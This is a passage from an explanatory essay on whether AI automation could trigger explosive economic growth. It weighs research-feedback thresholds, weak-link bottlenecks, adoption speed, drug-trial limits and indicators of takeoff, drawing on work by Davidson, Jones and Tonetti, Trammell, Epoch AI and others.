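The reported threshold is the same. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column Davidson, Halperin and colleagues wrote after July 2026, repeats that 13 percent is enough if AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector. The figure therefore still stands, although the working paper's abstract omits it and leads with a simulation. The close match with the rough sum is partly luck, because the inputs are uncertain. If the return to software research were 2, the sum would put the threshold at 12 percent. If the return to chip research were half as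 large, the threshold would be 20 percent.

The result depends mostly on chips. In the paper's calibration, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. But Trammell and Korinek point out that the return of 5 assumes chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries. Advances in optics, chemistry and software have helped them greatly, so the true return to their own research is probably lower, and the threshold higher.

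Growth speeds up well before the threshold. If each gain leads to another half as large, the gains add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or twice the original gain. If each is nine-tenths as large as the one before, the total is ten times the original. In the paper's model, growth doubles once AI does 8 percent of tasks. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would then grow by 4 percent, which would be a great improvement but not explosive growth.

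### A singularity within six years

In the simulation, AI instead does all software research but only 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. In the rough sum, fully automating software research contributes 1 and automating 5 percent of the other tasks adds about 0.3, so the total is comfortably above the threshold.

That result depends heavily on the return to software research. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate slightly above 1, from a review which found that the computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly. But those researchers also had far more computers for their experiments. Davidson and colleagues write that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed for a given result has fallen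 by about two-thirds a year since 2012. If research effort were measured by computing, the return to software research would be about 0.9 using that two-thirds estimate and 0.6 using the review's estimate of one-half. The rough sum still gives an explosion at 0.9 but falls just short at 0.6. These figures compare different periods, so they can't settle the matter, but they show that the six-year result is close enough to the threshold that a different measure of research effort could reverse it.

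The authors call the simulation a "back-of-the-envelope calibration" and warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to diverge. Their main simplification is to ignore weak links, which are tasks that are hard to speed up and hold back everything that depends on them. The economists Jones and Tonetti include weak links in their model and find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly. Davidson and colleagues agree that weak links matter, but calculate that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

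Another reason for doubt is that machines have taken over far more than 13 percent of the tasks that people did in 1900, yet growth did not explode, partly because people moved into new kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek reply that human abilities are finite, so machines that could match all of them could also do any new job that people invented. This is a good answer for complete automation but not for 13 percent, because people would still have plenty of abilities that machines lacked and could again find new uses for them.

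Automation has gone furthest in software research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. No comparable figure exists for farms, hospitals or chip factories, so nobody can say how close the whole economy is to either threshold.

Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, has also estimated the odds for each loop separately, assuming that AI already does all AI research. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating at about 50 percent. It gives 65 percent for better chip designs alone and 80 percent for making more chips. A return of 5 would put chip design far past the threshold, so odds of 65 percent suggest that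 Forethought doesn't take the figure of 5 at face value.

### Falling research productivity

Sceptics start from the same research by Bloom's team, which found that US research productivity, the growth each researcher produces, has halved every 13 years. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, says this evidence "would seem to severely undercut" any forecast that relies on a feedback loop in research.

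Falling research productivity does less damage than it seems to, as chips show. The condition that L exceeds B means that technology must more than double each time research productivity halves. Chips meet this condition easily. Their efficiency doubled every 18 months while the research workforce doubled about every seven and a half years, so research productivity halved about every seven and a half years, but chips became 32 times as efficient in that time. Research productivity halves more slowly in the economy as a whole, but the economy fails the condition because its technology improves by only about a quarter between halvings.

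Erdil and Besiroglu replied that even the economy-wide figure of 0.32 gives explosive growth if machines do enough of the other work. The essay argues that 0.32 won't last, because the return will drift towards zero as the number of AI researchers keeps growing without a major breakthrough. It compares this to Qatar, where employers can hire an almost unlimited number of guest workers and each extra one adds little. But the 0.32 figure already reflects decades in which the research workforce multiplied and growth stayed roughly steady, so a drift towards zero would be a change from the past. The comparison with Qatar is also limited, because guest workers add labour without adding much to technology.

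The return might rise when machines do the research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that L/B would be about 3/5 if average ability had not fallen as more people became researchers. AI developers can avoid that fall by copying their best model. If machines do all the research and L/B is 3/5, the condition above requires a capital share of only 40 percent, not far above today's one-third.

The essay also objects that gains in one industry may not add up to gains for the whole economy. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in making pizza more cheaply, but eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and a better pizza oven doesn't help make those. This objection works against models with a single kind of technology. Davidson and colleagues' network of sectors partly answers it, because AI workers made cheaper by better software could research hamburgers as well as pizza.

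The essay's other main argument rests on economist Thomas Philippon's finding that American productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. That trend broke only once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. The essay predicts that AI will cause another such break. Suppose productivity has been rising each year by 2 percent of today's level and AI makes the yearly amount ten times as large. Growth would jump to 20 percent, then fall to 6.7 percent after ten years because the same amount is being added to a larger total. Life would change enormously in that decade without runaway growth.

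Both sides extrapolate from a century in which people did the research. Philippon's straight line and Bloom's 0.32 describe what human researchers achieved, so they can't show what would happen if the number of researchers rose with output. The essay is less sceptical than its title suggests. It predicts an intelligence explosion that speeds up science, and questions only whether the economy would ever grow by 30 percent a year for long.

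### How many researchers can work at once?

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds a complication that applies even if L exceeds B. All the models above assume that enough extra researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try an improvement, test it and build on the result. At any moment, only a limited number of engineers can work usefully, and adding more doesn't speed up progress.

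Better tools raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. A good simulator lets engineers test many changes at the same time, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents stops them from duplicating one another's work. In a simple model, these tools raise the limit in proportion to A^q. If q is 1 or more, the limit never constrains research and the old condition holds. If q is lower, the condition becomes qL > B, which is harder to meet, and any explosion takes longer. If qL equals B, growth may be faster than before but stays steady.

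Nobody knows what q is for AI research. Human research teams were seldom large enough to reach the limit, so it is hard to estimate from past data. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when extra agents stop helping. AI agents have an advantage over people because they can share code and results without years of training, but they also have a disadvantage because copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

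Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. The new limit mainly affects the timing, and it most weakens forecasts like a simulation that reaches infinity in six years.

### Epoch's model of an automated economy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a more detailed model, which simulates investment in computing, improvements in AI algorithms and the tasks that AI takes over as a result. Unlike the 13 percent calculation, the model allows slow tasks to hold back fast ones.

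The results are still dramatic. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. They reserve "explosive" for growth above 30 percent a year, which takes automation of between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. (This is a numerical bar, unlike the condition that the growth rate must keep rising, and a steady exponential could pass it.)

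They then made three changes to the model to lower its predicted growth. In the revised model, AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less, investors are unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, and people who lose their work to AI can't move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI did 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

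The acceleration comes mainly from an enormous increase in AI workers rather than from faster discovery across the economy. The model includes research on AI but leaves out general productivity growth, so it is little help in judging whether research gains outrun diminishing returns in medicine or engineering. Another Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, supports this emphasis. It attributes about half of past growth in labour productivity to workers having more capital and much of the rest to things like better management, which leaves a fairly small part for research.

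The model fits the present poorly. It calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The first two of the three changes reduce that to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual investment. The default version also predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027, while the IMF forecasts 3.4 percent. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's figure extremely unlikely. They treat the model as a source of qualitative lessons and conclude that nobody should be very confident either way.

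The model makes it hard to argue that slow tasks rule out fast growth in principle, but it also implies that investors should have spent a quarter of world output on AI, so it seems to be missing something important about what holds them back. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) make a similar point about the whole literature in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They write that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking numbers can easily produce explosive growth, but that the real economy would have to satisfy several demanding assumptions at once. They consider 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline for rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues' model gives when AI does 8 percent of tasks. They have also bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033, a bet they would lose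 if a singularity came six years from now.

### Could anything other than AI do it?

The models above all use AI, but the condition doesn't require it. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what any technology would have to do to cause explosive growth, and answered by looking at investors.

People save only if the return makes up for waiting. The faster they expect to get rich, the higher the return they want, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Hanson writes this as

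required return = 3 percent + growth in consumption per person

When consumption grows by 2 percent a year, investors want a 5 percent return. If it grew by 30 percent, they would want 33 percent. In a competitive market, even the worst project that gets funded has to offer the return investors want, so a technology that causes explosive growth must raise the return on that project, whether it is a bakery, a bridge or a training course.

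Making a few projects very profitable is not enough, because investors would race to be first and start earlier and earlier until the extra profit was gone. Making one input free would not help much either. Hanson's example is electricity. Consumers paid more for delivery than for generation, so free generation would have had only a minor effect at first. He concluded that no technology so far had come close to meeting the condition, and that anyone who expects one to should explain why in ordinary economic terms.

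Cheap reactors, supermaterials and reusable rockets all fail this test. Each would raise A in one part of the economy, but none would make R rise in step with A. Free electricity, for example, would give a country more scientists only by letting it afford to pay more of them. Robots are again the exception on Wang's list, but they depend on AI.

Hanson allowed that ordinary technologies could together bring about explosive growth, which is the nearest thing in growth theory to a mundane singularity. He measured the world's savings as a share of the most it could save, and found that this share had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. If the trend continued, the share would approach 100 percent around 2150, and growth could then become very fast.

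In Hanson's model, the share has fallen since 1995, to roughly 61 percent. It equals total growth divided by the required return, and the current figure is based on world output growing by about 3.4 percent a year and population by about 0.85 percent. Much of the rise before 1995 came from population growth, which sped up from 0.4 percent a year in 1750 to 1.4 percent in 1995 and has slowed since. Hanson's figure for 1750 also relies on data from only two countries.

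A population feedback loop once met the condition without AI. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas for better farming. Tom Davidson (2021), in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses this loop to explain why growth sped up over thousands of years. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more people. Growth then settled at the steady rate g = Ln/B, with the increase in researchers balancing the increasing difficulty of problems. Restoring the loop would require birth rates to rise with income, and even then each new researcher would take more than twenty years to raise and train.

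## How bottlenecks and slow adoption limit growth

Automated research could make discovery much faster, but that alone would not change how people live. Somebody still has to turn each discovery into a product, mass-produce it and get people to reorganise their work around it. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, a period that saw the arrival of electric light, aircraft, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes that an office computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet growth did not speed up, and AI might only keep it at 2 percent for longer.

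### Weak-link arithmetic

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take an hour each. A machine that does five of them instantly cuts the job to five hours, so a worker finishes twice as many jobs. A machine that does nine of them instantly cuts it to one hour, and output rises tenfold. Making the machine even better at those nine tasks adds nothing. For n tasks with productivities y₁ to yₙ,

output = n / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/yₙ)

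This is the harmonic mean. A task with infinite productivity adds zero to the sum in brackets, so if a share s of the tasks becomes infinitely productive and the rest stay at 1, output is 1/(1 − s). Most of the gain comes as s approaches 1. Making the first half of the tasks infinitely productive doubles output, and so does going from 90 percent of tasks to 95 percent.

The harmonic mean is one case of a more general formula. Economists use σ, the elasticity of substitution, to measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If s is the share of all costs that goes to the tasks in question, making them infinitely productive multiplies output by

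(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this formula reduces to the harmonic mean. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) prefer 0.3, a lower value that makes slow tasks limit output more.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
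| All thinking work, a third of costs | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of costs | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine-tenths of costs | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The columns differ so much that the argument depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They treat these estimates, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, as an upper limit. Their more persuasive evidence is that the share of American business income going to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computers became widespread. If computing could easily have replaced other things, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

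The second row probably understates the gain because it holds the rest of the economy fixed, as if the office workers whose tasks had become free sat idle. If they all moved to the remaining kinds of work and did that work as well as the people already there, the one-time gain in output would be about 48 percent at σ = 0.3, compared with 19 percent in the table.

### What automation has contributed so far

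Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. They used official figures for American private business from 1950 to 2023, for farming over nearly the same period, and for four other industries from 1987 to 2017. No statistics office records which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each. In private business, the estimated share of tasks automated rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over a little under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

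A firm has no reason to replace a worker with a machine until the machine is at least as cheap, so the firm saves almost nothing when it first switches. The benefit comes later, because machines keep improving and people barely do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity grows faster than workers' by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker when the firm buys it is twice as productive as the worker 20 years later.

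They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and more capital don't explain, actually rose by 1.2 percent a year. Without new automation, 87 percent of that growth would have disappeared, because machines would have become very good at a third of the tasks while the other two-thirds limited growth. For carmaking, where the calculation starts in 1987, the loss is 57 percent.

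These results depend on ChatGPT's estimates, which the paper calls a "heroic measurement". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum difference between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. The history is therefore only a plausible reading of the data.

The projections build on the same figures. In the cautious projection, automation continues as it has since 1950. Better machines help people find new ideas, new ideas lead to more automation, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the fast projection, machines in every industry improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential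 tasks always need people. In the version presented in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk from May (Jones 2026), growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

The two projections differ in the strength of the feedback from automation to ideas and back, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The fast projection has a Φ of about 2. The cautious one has 0.95, which is just short of the threshold and implies that growth will eventually reach 19 percent a year, although the economy takes far more than a century to get there. So even the best-known case for slow growth leads to extremely fast growth in the end, unless some tasks can never be automated. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed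 pace at which people themselves improve. For the next 75 years nobody could tell these futures apart from the growth figures.

### If machines take over the slow tasks too

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. In their best reply, optimists accept the arithmetic but dispute how long the slow tasks will stay slow. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), predicts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Once machines do all the essential work, σ no longer matters much, because slow human tasks no longer hold back growth. Growth would then be limited by other things, such as energy.

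For that forecast to hold, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks that need people every year, about 20 times the rate since 1950. That would cut the share of tasks that need people from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent in 2030. At the computer industry's past rate of 4.2 percent a year, the same cut would take 70 years.

The blogger expects a break because older machines did one job each, while what modern AI systems learn in one job carries over to others. Tasks might therefore be automated in large groups instead of one at a time. Jones and Tonetti must assume that this won't happen, or at least not for jobs such as rewiring a renovated house or calming a confused patient at night. The blogger must assume that it will happen for physical work as it has for thinking, and that factories can then make enough robots.

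The blogger's assumption already looks better for mental work. The same kind of model writes software and proves theorems, and data that end in 2023 or earlier don't reflect this. There is much less evidence for physical work, and the supply of robots is also a problem. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in factories in 2024, nearly all of them arms that do a few fixed jobs. If production doubled every year after that, the world would have one robot for every ten workers by about 2033. This timeline makes rapid growth in 2030 very unlikely but doesn't rule it out for 2040.

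Philip Trammell doubts that economists should divide work into separate tasks. In an Epoch AI podcast, he gives the example of a researcher who has to write him an email and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI could write the email, but she would then have to study its wording before the call, so it is quicker to write it herself. AI saves her no time until it can do both tasks, and then it saves all the time she spent on them. If much work is like this, the effects of AI will come later and more suddenly than task-based models predict.

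### How hard is the thing to build?

The share of tasks is also a poor guide to how long a particular machine takes to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult the things they expect it to invent are. Some predict molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two of automated AI research. These predictions assume that the main obstacle is a shortage of brilliant workers. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI itself will improve very quickly once AI research is automated, but this doesn't settle how soon such spacecraft would be built and flown.

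It proposes that researchers choose one technology and define it exactly, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate the time and materials needed. Such engineering forecasts have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough to reach space and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful forecasts as its examples and that the failures might look much worse.

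Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks. This surprisingly fast estimate may be the only public one that makes explicit assumptions about AI. If it is right, physics sets a very loose limit on energy, and the tighter limit is the supply of robots, which Binder takes as given.

Estimates of this kind give the shortest possible time. They don't account for whether anyone will buy the machine at its price or whether regulators will permit it. NuScale's reactor in Idaho, for example, was never built because of its price, not because of the physics.

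### The pace of institutions

Even a finished technology takes time to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use them, and the slow process of people changing how they work. A breakthrough in methods can be sudden, but they expect the economic effects to take decades.

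People who expect slow adoption cite electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. Large gains came only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they managed and hired people. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity figures.

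Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

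Counting users can overstate AI's effect on the economy. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study that reported these figures estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which amounts to assuming that an hour of work with AI produces 25 percent more than an hour without it.

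The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

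These figures show that individuals start using AI without waiting for their institutions, but the figures don't measure how much work has changed. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may well treat patients better, yet the hospital still has the same number of beds and nurses. Narayanan and Kapoor measure hours of use, which is closer to what matters for output, but their figure is now more than two years old.

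The criticism of the slow-adoption argument is much stronger for AI companies themselves. They know how to use AI, few regulations restrict them, and bad code is usually easy to undo. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was probably modest, but the amount of code merged at Anthropic had surged by 2026, so the effect is probably no longer modest. An intelligence explosion needs adoption only inside a few laboratories, so slow adoption in hospitals would delay the benefits to most people but not the explosion itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that industries which need robots and refitted factories face higher barriers.

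Harm can also spread faster than benefit, because one broken link is enough to make a chain useless. Jones points out that someone with an AI that excels at software could do great damage by hacking the financial system long before the same AI had made anyone much richer.

### Ten years to test a drug

Narayanan and Kapoor use drug testing as an example of a hard limit, because society won't let researchers experiment on people as freely as a program can practise chess. For the period 2011 to 2020, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get through human trials and official review, including 1.3 years for the review. Only about 8 percent of the drugs that entered trials reached the market.

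Laboratory and animal work before clinical trials takes perhaps another five years. If AI made that work instantaneous, the total would fall from 15.5 years to 10.5. If it also made the review instantaneous, 9.2 years of clinical trials would remain, so development would be about 1.7 times as fast. As in the earlier weak-link arithmetic, the slowest task limits the speedup, and here that task is waiting for patients' bodies to respond.

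Intelligence can do more to reduce failures in drug trials. Only 29 percent of drugs that enter the second of the three trial stages pass it, and those that fail often do so because they don't work as researchers hoped. A better understanding of biology could double that pass rate, and then twice as many drugs would succeed for the same number of trials.

Money can also shorten some waits by paying for larger trials. Pfizer's covid vaccine trial needed about 170 infections to show that the vaccine worked. With about 43,000 volunteers during a pandemic, it reached that number in under four months, and doubling the number of volunteers would have roughly halved the time. But a larger trial still takes five years to show what a drug does after five years. A blood test that reliably predicted later illness would avoid this wait, but researchers first need long trials to prove that the test is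 reliable.

Each drug faces the delay, but many drugs can be tested at the same time. If AI found a thousand good candidates in 2027, patients might see few benefits until the mid-2030s and then a great many at once, provided there were enough clinics and volunteers. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth.

### What an economic takeoff should look like

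In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for whether an economy was approaching a singularity and concluded that a singularity wasn't near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes three of these tests among its twelve indicators. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus expected to rise, because the ratio could fall if machines became very productive at making other machines.

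The table begins with the indicators that should move early. The readings date from June 2026, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI indicators.

| Indicator | Why it should rise | Evidence of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate over ten years | People who expect to be much richer want a higher return before they will save | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Firms need computers to run AI | Mild |
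| Software as a share of software and research assets | AI makes software more valuable | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Ideas and programs matter more | Strong |
| Electricity generation | Data centres and robots need power | Mild |
| Total energy use | A larger stock of machines uses more energy | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Machines replace labour, pushing the share towards 100 percent | Strong |
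| Capital's share of what buyers pay for electronics, traced through all suppliers | At 100 percent, machines make machines without any labour | Neutral |
| The highest such share in any industry | The first self-copying industry would show up here | Neutral |
| Growth of output, of output per hour and of total factor productivity (three indicators) | These measure the takeoff itself | Neutral for all three |

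The lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff", and even the two strong readings are weaker than they look. It estimates the range each indicator would probably fall in if it had stayed around its 2010 level, then counts a figure in the top fifth of that range as mild evidence and one in the top twentieth as strong. Both strong readings come from indicators that were already climbing before modern AI, and such indicators can score well just by continuing to climb. Five of the twelve indicators are in the top fifth, compared with the two or three expected by chance if the indicators were unrelated.

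Interest rates are the most useful early sign because they depend on what investors expect. Under Hanson's rule, investors who expected growth of 30 percent a year would want a return at least that high. Rates are somewhat high by recent standards but far below that. Investors could be wrong, and rates also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing.

A flat capital share of income would not rule out faster growth either. In Jones and Tonetti's middle projection, where machines take over nearly all tasks but never every one, capital's share stays below 40 percent while growth accelerates.

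### Growth in 2026

Wang's baseline of one doubling every 25 years is a growth rate of 2.8 percent a year. The table compares that rate with IMF figures for output and Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for American productivity.

| | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's baseline | 2.8 percent | 25 |
| World output, 2000–2025 average | 3.4 percent | 21 |
| World output, 2026 forecast | 3.1 percent | 23 |
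| American output, 2026 forecast | 2.3 percent | 30 |
| American output per hour, late 2019 to late 2025 | about 2 percent | about 35 |

The world economy has been growing slightly faster than Wang's baseline for a quarter of a century, mostly because poorer countries have been catching up. Its growth is still well short of the 5.3 percent that his lowest level requires. American productivity growth has recovered from 1.5 percent a year in 2007–2019, but only to about its average since 1947 of 2.1 percent.

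Output figures could miss part of a real transformation. Trammell imagines an empire in which horses are the only thing anyone can own. Doubling the number of horses doubles measured consumption, so with enough horses the empire would be richer on paper than modern America, even though nobody there could buy a laptop or an antibiotic. Conversely, output figures can understate the gains when new goods appear. Epoch AI argues that measured growth could fall while machines took over all work. Still, it would be strange for a takeoff to leave all economic figures, including electricity use and interest rates, near their usual levels.

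Growth in 2026 is ordinary, as both sides of the weak-link argument would expect, so it doesn't show which side is right. The next few years could provide better evidence. In Jones and Tonetti's fast projection, American growth passes 6 percent by 2030, which would be easy to notice. In their cautious projection, growth rises so slowly that ordinary booms and recessions would hide the change for decades.
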